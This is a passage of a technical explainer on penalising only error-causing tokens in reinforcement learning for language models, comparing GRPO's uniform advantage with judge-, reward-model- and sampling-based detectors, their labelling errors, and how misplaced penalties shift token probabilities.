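# Penalising only the tokens that cause an error: what happens when the penalty lands on the wrong ones

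## How a model is trained with penalties on single tokens

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the score can come from a simple check of the final answer, which shows whether the answer is wrong but not where the mistake occurred. With an error-token penalty, a person or a program first picks out the tokens responsible for the mistake, and training then lowers the probability of only those tokens. Researchers have tried this mostly on mathematical reasoning, with open models of up to about eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results may not carry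 over to larger models or other kinds of work.

Take a small shopping problem. Pens cost £2 for three; what do 12 pens cost with 10% off? The right answer is £7.20. Suppose a model produces two wrong answers, run A and run B, which share their first four steps:

1. Twelve pens make four groups of three.
2. Four groups at £2 each cost £8.
3. 10% of £8 is £0.08.
4. £8 minus £0.08 is £7.92.

Run A stops there, with an answer of £7.92. Run B continues, correcting the discount to £0.80 in step 5, but it contains another error in step 6 and ends with an answer of £7.30. In both runs, step 3 is the first error, meaning the earliest incorrect step. Steps 1 and 2 are the good prefix, meaning the correct steps before it. Step 4 is hard to classify because it correctly subtracts a wrong number.

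### The policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes the standard setup, in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far and the action is the next token. A complete answer sampled from the model during training is a rollout, so runs A and B are two rollouts for the same prompt. The reward is the score. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, for example 1 for £7.20 and 0 for anything else.

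For every token in a rollout, training works out how to change the model's parameters so that this token becomes more likely in this context. It multiplies that change by a signed number, the token's advantage, and adds up the results:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $\eta$ for a small step size. *DRACO* (2026) explains that a positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it untouched. More precisely, a token with zero advantage adds nothing to the sum, but its probability can still change because all tokens share the same parameters. Doubling an advantage doubles that token's contribution to the sum.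 Practical algorithms also limit how far the policy can move, for example by clipping large changes or penalising distance from an earlier copy of the model.

The logarithm corrects for how often the model samples each token. Likely tokens appear in the sum more often, so without the logarithm they would be pushed more overall. The gradient of the logarithm divides by the token's probability, which evens this out.

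REINFORCE, the early method behind this formula, uses the reward itself as the multiplier, so with rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong answer would contribute nothing. The multiplier can be negative only after training subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) goes through the proof that this subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to one and the pushes that the baseline adds therefore cancel. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate of the update less noisy.

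The result of the subtraction is the advantage, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) defines as how much better or worse an action is than the value expected under the current policy. With an outcome reward of 1 or 0, the expected value is the success probability, the chance that the current model reaches a right answer if it continues from a given point. In run A that chance is presumably high after step 2 and much lower after step 3. An ideal advantage would therefore be near zero on steps 1 and 2 and sharply negative on the token that makes the discount £0.08.

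### One advantage for the whole answer

Working out the success probability at every token takes either a second trained model or a great deal of extra sampling. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, avoids both. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gives two reasons for dropping the second model: the memory and computation it needs, and the difficulty of making it accurate at each token when the reward usually arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead samples a group of rollouts for one prompt, scores them all, and compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

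$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

With an outcome reward, every token of rollout $i$ then receives this same $A_i$.

Suppose the model answers the pen question eight times and gets it wrong only in runs A and B. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token in the six right answers gets an advantage of +0.58, and each token in runs A and B gets −1.73. The penalty on a wrong answer depends on how many of the eight answers are right. If only one had been right, each token in the wrong answers would have received −0.38. If all eight had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

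Mishra and colleagues prove that the uniform advantage follows from two features of the set-up. The only reward comes at the end, so the total still to come is the same at every position in a rollout. GRPO also computes its baseline once per prompt and doesn't update it as the answer is generated. If the baseline tracked the probability of success through run A, it would fall at step 3, and different tokens would receive different advantages. GRPO can rank whole answers against one another, but it can't identify which part of an answer caused it to fail.

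So "twelve pens make four groups" receives the same −1.73 as the faulty discount. *Learning from Failures* (2026) explains that whenever a group of attempts includes some successes, its failures get uniformly negative advantages, even if they are partly correct. In *Cliff*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that the model gets the same penalty for a nearly complete solution with a minor error as for a completely incorrect attempt.

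For short answers, the harm is smaller than it sounds because the right answers in a group push the other way. According to *TTPO* (2026), this counterbalance offsets wrong penalties on sound tokens in ordinary GRPO. In the pen example, the offset can be exact: if all eight rollouts open with the same words for step 1, six pushes of +0.58 and two of −1.73 sum to zero, ignoring any adjustment for answer length. The method also works in practice. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* by Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), GRPO with only an outcome reward raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics by 5.6 percentage points in 32 rounds of training.

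The counterbalance fails when a sound step appears only in failed rollouts, perhaps because it begins an unusual route to the answer. In long answers, more tokens can also be penalised wrongly. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter rollouts, and gives rollout lengths ranging from about 500 tokens for primary-school word problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Models that act over many turns, browsing the web or editing code, routinely produce 100,000 tokens or more per attempt. *TACO* (2026) notes the same fault in models that call outside tools, where a correct call is penalised whenever a later call makes the answer wrong.

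In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) counted the steps before the first error in 3,000 incorrect rollouts, sampled at random from training. In 88% of the rollouts at least one step was correct, and the good prefix, meaning the steps before the first error, made up 34% of the steps on average. Later steps can also be correct. In run B, half of the steps come after the first error, and one of them, step 5, is a valid correction.

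### Penalising only the flagged tokens

An error-token penalty replaces the uniform number with a selective one. A detector reads the failed answer and flags the tokens responsible for the error. The detector can be a person, a judge model (a language model instructed to look for mistakes), a process reward model (a model trained to score each step of a solution) or a test that samples continuations from different points in the answer. The advantages are then

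$$A_t = \begin{cases} -\lambda & \text{if token } t \text{ carries a flag} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the developers choose. Applied to the pen example with a detector that makes no mistakes, the difference from GRPO looks like this:

| Step | Content | Status | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with an error-token penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
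| 1 | Four groups | Correct | −1.73 | 0 |
| 2 | £8 | Correct | −1.73 | 0 |
| 3 | 10% of £8 is £0.08 | First error | −1.73 | −λ |
| 4 | £8 − £0.08 = £7.92 | Correct subtraction of a wrong number | −1.73 | 0 |
| 5 (run B) | Discount should be £0.80 | Correct | −1.73 | 0 |
| 6 (run B) | Answer £7.30 | Second error | −1.73 | −λ |

The advantage of penalising single tokens is that a mostly sound answer is no longer penalised throughout for one slip. The model keeps its way of grouping the pens and loses some of its tendency to write £0.08. The penalty also doesn't depend on the other rollouts, so a question that the model fails eight times out of eight still produces an update, whereas GRPO would produce none. The drawback of this independence is that successful answers no longer counterbalance the penalties if training consists of penalties alone. *TTPO* has this problem because it applies GRPO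 to failed answers only, so it masks half of the tokens in each failed answer to limit the damage.

A detector that works on whole steps penalises all of step 3, "10% of £8 is £0.08", even though only the last digits are wrong. One that works on tokens could penalise just those digits. An early method, *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* (January 2024), aimed to do this. It trained a reward model to correct wrong solutions with as few edits as possible, so that the penalty would concentrate on the key tokens behind the wrong answer.

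Working schemes tend to depart from the pure form, in which only error-causing tokens receive negative rewards. *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every token in a step that a judge model flags, then normalises across the group. Liu and colleagues reward part or all of the good prefix and penalise what follows it. Han and colleagues likewise divide each failed answer at its first mistake and give the negative advantage to everything from there on, which in run B would include the valid correction in step 5. A personal project page, *VinePPO / CAL-GRPO* (2025), describes the pure form. It lists a gain from 38.5% to 42.3% on a set of primary-school word problems under the heading "Expected Results", so the figures are a forecast and not evidence.

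OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) compared feedback on each step of an answer with feedback on the final result alone. It argued that step-level feedback has a safety benefit in addition to any gain in accuracy, because it directly trains a model to follow reasoning that people endorse, whereas rewarding the result may reinforce a bad process that happens to end well. The experiment tested only how well two kinds of reward model picked correct solutions out of many candidates, and the one trained on steps did better. It did not test what happens when training lowers the probability of individual tokens in the model that writes the solutions.

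Finer credit also doesn't necessarily justify the extra computation. Singh and colleagues tested a reward that cuts each answer at five points, samples four continuations from every cut, and credits each segment with the change in the share of continuations that succeed. The continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward beat plain GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But plain GRPO could make 584 updates with the number of generated tokens this reward needed for 50, and it then finished 14.3 points ahead. At equal training time, plain GRPO was 7.8 points ahead. A judge model that reads each answer once should need less computation than sampling 20 continuations, so the result is stronger evidence against detectors that rely on sampling. Han and colleagues, who use a judge model as their detector, report that their method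 outperformed GRPO by 7% across 12 combinations of models and tasks in mathematics and coding.

### Where the penalty can land

All of this assumes that the flags are right. A detector can flag a sound token, which makes it a wrongly flagged token, or leave a faulty token unmarked, which is a missed error. And correct flags still leave the choice of $\lambda$. In the pen example the penalty can go wrong in these ways:

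- It can fall on a sound step before the error, as when a detector flags the £8 in step 2.
- It can fall on correct content after the error, such as the £0.80 in step 5 of run B.
- It can fall on no token at all. If the detector accepts the £0.08 in run A, every advantage in that run is zero, and the wrong answer passes without any correction.
- It can fall on the right token with too much force. The detector flags the £0.08 correctly, but $\lambda$ is so large that the update disturbs more than the model's handling of percentages.

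These faults can occur together. A detector that flags step 4 of run A instead of step 3 misses the error and penalises a correct subtraction.

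## Deciding which tokens caused the error, and how the labels go wrong

Detectors use three different meanings of "caused the error", and whether a flag is right depends on which one is meant. The cause can be a false step, which is wrong in itself whatever came before it, the first error in the rollout, or the most damaging step, which lowers the success probability most. Many labelling mistakes come from measuring one of these and treating the result as another.

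Suppose the model's success probability on the pen question is 0.80 before it writes anything, and then moves as follows in run A (the figures are illustrative):

| Step of run A | Success probability before and after | Change | False in itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Four groups | 0.80, 0.85 | +0.05 | No |
| 2. £8 | 0.85, 0.90 | +0.05 | No |
| 3. 10% of £8 is £0.08 | 0.90, 0.30 | −0.60 | Yes |
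| 4. £8 − £0.08 = £7.92, end of answer | 0.30, 0 | −0.30 | No |

Step 3 is the only false step, the first error and the step that most reduces the chance of success. Step 4 follows validly from step 3 but reduces the chance of success by a further 0.30. After step 3, the model still had a 30% chance of correcting its claim that a tenth of £8 is 8p. In step 4 it used the wrong figure and stopped, which removed that chance. A detector that penalises every fall in the chance of success would therefore flag step 4, but one that looks only for false steps would not.

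In run B, each meaning gives a different answer. Suppose the correction in step 5 brings the success probability back up to 0.85, and step 6 then ends the run with a wrong answer. Step 6 lowers the probability by 0.85, more than the 0.60 drop at step 3. The false steps are now 3 and 6, the first error is step 3, and the largest drop is at step 6.

How much a step lowers the expected reward also depends on the model. Zhang defines credit as the difference in expected reward between what the model wrote and some alternative, given a stated way of continuing from there. Changing the alternative or the continuation changes the credit. A model that habitually checks its arithmetic would lose less than 0.60 by writing £0.08 as a tenth of £8, though the step would be just as wrong.

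### Detectors that read the answer

CAPO uses a judge model to look for false steps directly. Xie and colleagues split each answer into numbered steps at the line breaks and give the judge these steps, the question and a reference solution. The judge returns the numbers of the wrong steps. The judges had 70 to 72 billion parameters, and the models being trained had 1 to 7 billion. Xie and colleagues instruct the judge not to count a step as wrong merely because it uses an earlier wrong result, so in run A a good judge should list step 3 but not step 4.

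The judge is a language model that samples its text, so two readings of the same answer can list different steps. CAPO therefore collects four readings and combines them by a vote. Intersection voting flags a step only if all four readings list it. Majority voting flags a step if at least half of them do, so two are enough. Union voting flags a step if any reading lists it.

Intersection voting worked better for the two smallest models. Its average accuracy over all benchmarks was 18.8% on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, against 16.9% for majority voting, and 32.3% against 32.0% on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Majority voting worked better for the larger models, with 30.4% against 29.4% at 3 billion parameters and 37.0% against 36.3% at 7 billion. Xie and colleagues suggest that intersection voting holds stronger models back because a single reading might wrongly flag a valid but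 complex step. But under their rule, one mistaken reading can't cause a penalty. It seems more likely that the larger models lost more from the errors that intersection voting missed. All but one of the accuracy gaps are a point or less, so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from the pattern.

Judges typically err by accepting a false step that reads plausibly, especially on hard problems. They can also flag a correct step because the model solved the problem differently from the reference solution. Removing the reference from CAPO's judge barely changed the average accuracy of the trained 7-billion-parameter model (37.9%, against 38.0% with it). Xie and colleagues suspect that a reference written in a different style can confuse the judge.

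A process reward model reads the question and the steps so far, then gives the latest step a score between 0 and 1. The developers choose a threshold and flag the steps that score below it. VPPO, which Liu and colleagues propose in *Save the Good Prefix*, uses a threshold to locate the first error. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also flags more sound steps.

Most of these models score each step without reference to the scores before it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, instead have the model estimate two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step breaks an argument that was sound so far, and $\beta_t$, the chance that it repairs a broken one. The probability $p_t$ that the argument is sound after step $t$ is then

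$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

In run B, a good model of this kind would give step 3 a high $\alpha$, step 5 a high $\beta$ and step 6 a high $\alpha$. A low $p_t$ means that an error is still unresolved, but the latest step may be valid. For example, $p_t$ should be low after step 4 of run A, although the subtraction is valid. A threshold on $p_t$ alone would therefore flag step 4, so a developer who wants only the false steps would have to use $\alpha_t$.

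### Detectors that sample continuations

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, measure the success probability by having the model finish the answer nine times from the end of each step. The share of right answers estimates the success probability at that point. A step's advantage is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step gets the same advantage.

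In one example, a problem about complex numbers, the estimated chance of success rises from 0.4 to 1.0 when the model expands a product correctly, and no other step changes it. Most steps in the data barely alter the chance of success. Training worked better with more continuations. On competition mathematics, a 1.1-billion-parameter model reached 19.9% with one continuation per point, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. The standard alternative, training a second model to predict success, reached 18.1%.

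The typical mistake of this detector is to take sampling noise for a real fall. Take step 2 of run A, which raises the true success probability from 0.85 to 0.90, and sample eight continuations on each side of it. Let $X$ be the number of right answers among the eight from before the step, and $Y$ the number among the eight from after it. Both follow binomial distributions, and the step appears to do harm whenever $Y$ is smaller than $X$:

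$$P(Y < X) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} P(X=k)\,P(Y<k) \approx 0.24$$

A sound and useful step looks harmful in about 24% of cases, neutral in 30% and helpful in 46%. Most of that 24% comes from one situation, in which all eight continuations from before the step succeed and at least one of the eight from after it fails. The first happens 27% of the time and the second 57%, so both happen together 15 or 16% of the time.

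In VinePPO these mistakes largely cancel. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that their estimate is unbiased for any number of continuations, so over many updates step 2 receives its true advantage of +0.05 on average. An error-token penalty applies only when the value appears to fall. Step 2 then gets $-\lambda$ about a quarter of the time and zero otherwise, so the noise causes training to steadily discourage a good step.

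Sampling more continuations reduces false alarms slowly. With 64 continuations per point, step 2 still appears harmful about 16% of the time, and it takes around 256 to bring that down to 4%. Ignoring small falls takes less compute. If the detector flags a step only when the count drops by at least three out of eight, it flags step 2 about 1% of the time. But it misses the real error in step 3 in about 7% of cases, compared with 0.5% when any fall counts.

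To train Phi-4, a language model from December 2024, Microsoft used a variant called pivotal token search, which narrows the flag to one token. The search estimates the probability of success at both ends of a stretch of text. If the two estimates differ by more than a set amount, it splits the stretch in two and repeats the comparison on each part, until it reaches single tokens that cause a large change. Microsoft then trained the model to prefer a token that raises the probability of success over one that lowers it in the same context.

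This saves sampling where nothing happens, but the search can miss an error that the model later repairs. In run B, the success probability is 0.90 before step 3 and 0.85 after step 5. A search that compares only those two points finds a change of 0.05 and doesn't check steps 3 to 5 individually, so it misses the £0.08 there.

Zhang notes that returning a model to an earlier point also adds some noise, because feeding the text back in does not restore the model's precise internal state. If the model edits files or browses the web, the developers must restore the outside environment as well.

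### Labels that depend on the model

Many process reward models learn from labels based on sampled continuations, so they also learn the errors that sampling introduces. The labelling rule is often very lenient. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a data set in which a model generated 16 continuations from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one reached the right answer.

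This rule mislabels the last two steps of run A. The success probability after step 3 is 0.30, so at least one of 16 continuations succeeds 99.7% of the time, and the rule then labels this false step correct. After step 4 the answer is complete and wrong, so no continuation can succeed, and the rule labels the step bad even though its subtraction is valid.

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe this as policy-dependent label noise, because the label depends on what the sampling model does next. A false step gets a good label if the model later repairs it, and a sound step gets a bad label if the model's later reasoning fails, for example when it sets up the right equation and then can't solve it. If the model succeeds from a sound step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail about two times in three.

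In a comparison on PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions that people have marked step by step, labels from sampling agreed with the human labels on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models did the sampling. Larger models were not consistently better. General-purpose models with 7 and 14 billion parameters both scored 61.0% and one with 32 billion scored 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 66.5%. This would make sense if stronger models repair more errors, because each repair makes a wrong step look correct.

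Their correction uses a judge to check whether each successful continuation explicitly fixed the step in question. If it did, the success no longer counts in the step's favour. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 66.7% and 71.0%. The correction can't fix the labels of sound steps marked as errors, because a later failure doesn't show whether the earlier step was right. For those, Xie, Xu and colleagues train a process reward model, replace any labels that differ greatly from its scores with those scores, and train again. This could reinforce the model's own mistakes, although accuracy improved in their tests.

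Li and colleagues instead filtered the data, keeping answers that contained both good and bad steps and whose good steps had high success rates. A process reward model trained on a tenth of the data, selected this way, did as well as one trained on the full set. So at least in their visual reasoning tasks, label quality mattered more than quantity.

It's debatable whether all of this is noise. Xie, Xu and colleagues hold that whether a step is correct depends on the reasoning and shouldn't change with the model. Kazemnejad and colleagues hold that training should use the current model's chance of success, because it determines how much a step contributes to the expected reward. Sampled labels don't reliably show which steps are false, but they are a reasonable guide to which steps the current model should avoid. Labels used for that purpose go out of date, because the equation that the model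 couldn't solve becomes a good step once training improves its algebra.

### Rewriting the answer and running the code

Another way to find the faulty tokens is to correct the answer with as few edits as possible and see which tokens changed, as *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint* does. But the tokens that have to change are not always the false ones. Correcting run A means changing £0.08 to £0.80 in step 3, but the £0.08 and £7.92 in step 4 then have to change too. If every edited token is flagged, the penalty also falls on the valid subtraction in step 4. A rewriter that only has to correct the final answer could do worse, because it could change £7.92 to £7.20 in a single edit and leave the mistake in step 3.

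*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a detector to score individual tokens in a different kind of task, following instructions such as "do not use the word 'ride'". To create training examples, one language model rewrites a good response with minimal changes so that it breaks one instruction, and another marks the relevant passages. Running the detector takes only 7.8% of the computing time for training. When a response contains the forbidden word, the detector's scores rise sharply at that word.

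A penalty on single tokens can only fall on something the model wrote, so it can't target an omission. In one example, the instruction requires the response to begin with "My Answer:", but the response begins with "Answer:" instead. The detector's scores drop to near zero across the whole response because the missing word has no token. Mathematical solutions have the same problem when the model forgets a case or leaves out a condition.

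With code, developers can run the program and record an execution trace of which lines ran and what value each variable held. A detector can then flag the line where a value first goes wrong, but it needs the right values for comparison, from a reference program or from checks inside the code. Without them, the trace shows only where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake. For example, a function might filter a list with the wrong comparison sign, leaving the list empty, and then divide by its length ten lines later. The program crashes at the division, but the faulty token is the comparison sign.

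### How often detectors find the first error

The usual test is ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error, if there is one. A detector scores a point on a wrong solution only if it names exactly that step, and on a correct solution only if it flags nothing. The overall score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so a detector can't do well by flagging everything or nothing. Xie, Xu and colleagues report these results, in per cent:

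| Detector | School problems: wrong / correct solutions | Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH): wrong / correct solutions | Average F1 over four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 70.0 / 91.2 | 45.2 / 65.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 62.8 / 96.9 | 36.6 / 90.9 | 61.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on sampled labels | 32.4 / 91.7 | 14.2 / 73.0 | 31.5 |
| Their own model, trained on corrected labels | 65.5 / 95.1 | 32.9 / 61.9 | 57.4 |
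| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on filtered labels | 72.0 / 96.4 | 55.2 / 83.0 | 73.5 |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is one of the two judges in CAPO. Tested without the reference solution that CAPO provides, it identified the first error in little more than a third of wrong solutions to the hardest problems. In the rest, it may have flagged a sound step before the error, flagged a later step or accepted the whole solution. The scores don't separate these outcomes, which have very different effects on training.

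Among newer detectors, the 4-billion-parameter model by Gan and colleagues scores 65.8, or 64.5 if it can't represent repairs. GPT-4o and the Qwen2.5 models are from 2024 and early 2025. Today's strongest models are much better at mathematics, so they would presumably make better judges, at a higher price per answer.

A better ProcessBench score doesn't guarantee better training. Gan and colleagues used several process reward models to supply rewards for questions on which every sampled answer had failed. Training with their own reward model raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 65.4%, compared with 63.0% for plain GRPO. Training with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has a higher ProcessBench score than theirs, raised it to only 63.3%. Training with a process reward model built from human labels alone gave 59.0%, slightly below the 59.2% measured before this training.

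### How many penalties land on sound steps

A detector can be right about most steps and still misplace most of its penalties, because sound steps usually outnumber false ones. Suppose 1 step in 10 is false, and the detector flags 80% of false steps and 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 steps, it flags 8 of the 10 false steps and 9 of the 90 sound steps. Nine of the 17 penalties, or 53%, land on sound steps. In general, if a share $p$ of steps is false and the detector flags a share $r$ of false steps and $f$ of sound ones, the misplaced share of penalties is

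$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + rp}$$

The share of misplaced penalties depends heavily on how common errors are. In the data that Li and colleagues studied, only 3.57% of steps were labelled bad, and at that rate the same detector would misplace 77% of its penalties. The 3.57% includes steps from successful answers, and some errors go unlabelled because the labelling rule is lenient. If half the steps were false, as may happen in failed answers that go wrong early, the misplaced share would drop to 11%. Running the detector only on failed answers therefore removes many wrong flags, even with no change to the detector.

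Voting changes both $r$ and $f$, and whether each rises or falls depends on the rule. If four readings by the same judge made their mistakes independently, CAPO's voting rules would change the example like this:

| Rule | False steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Penalties on sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 80% | 10% | 53% |
| All four agree (intersection) | 41% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
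| At least two agree (majority) | 97% | 5% | 33% |
| Any one is enough (union) | 99.8% | 34% | 76% |

Real readings are not independent. If a judge misreads an unusual method once, it will probably misread it all four times, and voting can't remove a mistake that every reading shares. Intersection voting also misses more than half of the false steps in this example, so many wrong answers would get no penalty on their actual error.

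*Rubrics to Tokens* tests flags that carry no information. It replaced the detector's scores with random weights, so that both rewards and penalties fell on arbitrary tokens, but kept the reward for the response as a whole. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, this training lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 83.4% to 70.4%. The model scored 83.0% after training with equal weights and 85.2% with the trained detector. On a second benchmark, IFBench, random and equal weights both gave 33.0%, so the damage from arbitrary flags varied greatly between tasks.

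## What a misplaced penalty does to the model's probabilities

A penalty lowers the probability of one token. The probabilities at each position must sum to one, so other tokens gain what that token loses. The gain goes mostly to tokens that were already likely, and the update contains no information about which of them is right.

### One penalty on one choice

At each position, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

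$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training follows the gradient of the logarithm of the sampled token's probability. For a sampled token $k$, $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $1 - p_k$ for the sampled token and $-p_i$ for any other. An update with step size $\eta$ and advantage $A$ therefore changes each logit by

$$\Delta z_i = \eta A\,(\mathbf{1}[i=k] - p_i)$$

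where $\mathbf{1}[i=k]$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest. This treats the logits as numbers that training can adjust directly. A real network adjusts them through weights that all contexts share, which adds the side effects described further down.

Take a model that is worse at percentages than the one in the earlier figures, and treat each sum of money as a single token. After "10% of £8 is", it gives £0.08 a probability of 0.70, the correct £0.80 a probability of 0.20, and £8 a probability of 0.10. It writes £0.08, and a detector flags it. With an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1, which is far larger than in real training, the effect is easy to see:

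| Next token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0.08 (penalised) | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.594 |
| £0.80 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.280 |
| £8 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.127 |

The penalty frees 0.106 of probability, and three quarters of it goes to the runner-up, £0.80. That is three times as much as £8 gains, although £0.80 was only twice as likely as £8 before the penalty.

Here the runner-up happens to be right. If £8 were the runner-up and £0.80 came third, the same correct flag would mostly replace one mistake with another. If the model already preferred the right amount, with £0.80 at 0.70 and £0.08 at 0.20, wrongly flagging £0.80 would raise the false £0.08 to 0.280. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases. A penalty makes the flagged amount less likely without singling out the right replacement, whereas rewarding the right amount makes it more likely at the expense of the wrong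 ones. In the original example, a reward of the same size on £0.80 would have raised it from 0.20 to 0.504.

### Why the push doesn't fade

The push on the penalised token's logit is proportional to $1-p_k$, so it grows as the token becomes less likely. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) derives the same factor for GRPO. A reward has the opposite behaviour: as the rewarded token approaches certainty, $1-p_k$ approaches zero and the push dies away. A penalty has no such natural stopping point. Applying the penalty from the table five times to the same stored answer gives:

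| Penalties so far | £0.08 (penalised) | £0.80 | £8 | Next push on the logit of £0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0.594 | 0.280 | 0.127 | −0.41 |
| 2 | 0.435 | 0.407 | 0.158 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.237 | 0.586 | 0.177 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.766 | 0.154 | −0.92 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.886 | 0.097 | −0.98 |

By the fifth penalty, the model has almost stopped writing £0.08, but the next push would be the strongest yet.

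The factor partly protects wrongly flagged tokens. The model is nearly certain of many tokens in a sound step, and a token with a probability of 0.99 receives a push of only 0.01, while one at 0.50 receives a push 50 times as large. Wrong flags therefore do damage mainly where the model had several plausible options, such as which method to try.

Training on answers the current model has just written (on-policy sampling) also limits the damage. The model produces a token of probability $p$ only a fraction $p$ of the time, so the average push is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.21 when $p$ is 0.70, 0.09 when $p$ is 0.10 and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. As the token becomes rarer, the model produces it and is penalised for it less often. With stored answers, the token keeps appearing in the training data however unlikely it has become.

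The protection works only on average, not for each penalty. A rollout of several thousand tokens will usually contain a few unlikely ones, and any that the detector flags get nearly the full push. Developers also often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, so later updates use answers from a slightly older policy.

### The squeezing effect

Penalising an unlikely token can lower the probability of tokens that received no penalty. If the model starts from the original probabilities and writes £8, the least likely of the three answers, and the detector correctly flags it, the logits change by +0.70 for £0.08, +0.20 for £0.80 and −0.90 for £8. The probabilities become 0.832, 0.144 and 0.024. Penalising a real error has therefore lowered the probability of the right answer, £0.80, from 0.20 to 0.144, and the most common mistake, £0.08, has gained all the probability that the other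 two lost.

The right answer's logit did rise, but the leader's rose by more, and only relative size matters in a softmax. For a small penalty on token $k$, another token $i$ gains probability only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_k$$

Here the right-hand side is 0.54 − 0.10 = 0.44, so £0.80 falls short. If the penalised token is the most likely one, the right-hand side is never above zero, and every other token gains probability.

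In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe how a penalty shifts probability between options, which they call the squeezing effect. For a simple model with one softmax choice, they prove that the penalised option loses probability and the most likely of the other options gains it. They also describe two tendencies that are not guaranteed. Likely options tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, more strongly when the model is already confident or the penalised option is already rare.

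Ren and Sutherland's evidence from language models comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to raise the preferred one relative to the rejected one. They used models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters and pairs written by other models or people, so the rejected answers were often ones the model would rarely produce. Almost all the kinds of response they tracked became less likely during training, including the preferred answers. To find where the probability had gone, they took the model's most probable token at each position in the preferred answer. The log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. These tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability could explain why some models repeat phrases after such training.

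They also tried training the model before DPO to imitate the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the later penalties would fall on likelier text. Before DPO, judge models slightly preferred the model trained only on preferred answers. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the model trained on both in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same weakness in models that handle images and text, and traces it to rejected answers that are too easy to dismiss but that training still pushes down disproportionately hard.

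Error-token penalties normally apply to answers the model has just written, so they should cause less squeezing than DPO on answers written by others. The single softmax also leaves out the rewards that usually accompany penalties. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) nevertheless counts GRPO among methods that rely on negative gradients, the updates that a negative advantage produces. The main difficulty in GRPO seems to come from the weights that contexts share rather than from squeezing.

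### How a penalty reaches other contexts

Before it computes the logits, the model condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector $h$. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights, $z = Wh$, and it uses the same matrix in every context. A penalty in context $u$ changes the matrix, which changes the logits in another context $v$ by

$$\Delta z_i(v) = \eta A\,(\mathbf{1}[i=k] - p_i(u))\;(h_u \cdot h_v)$$

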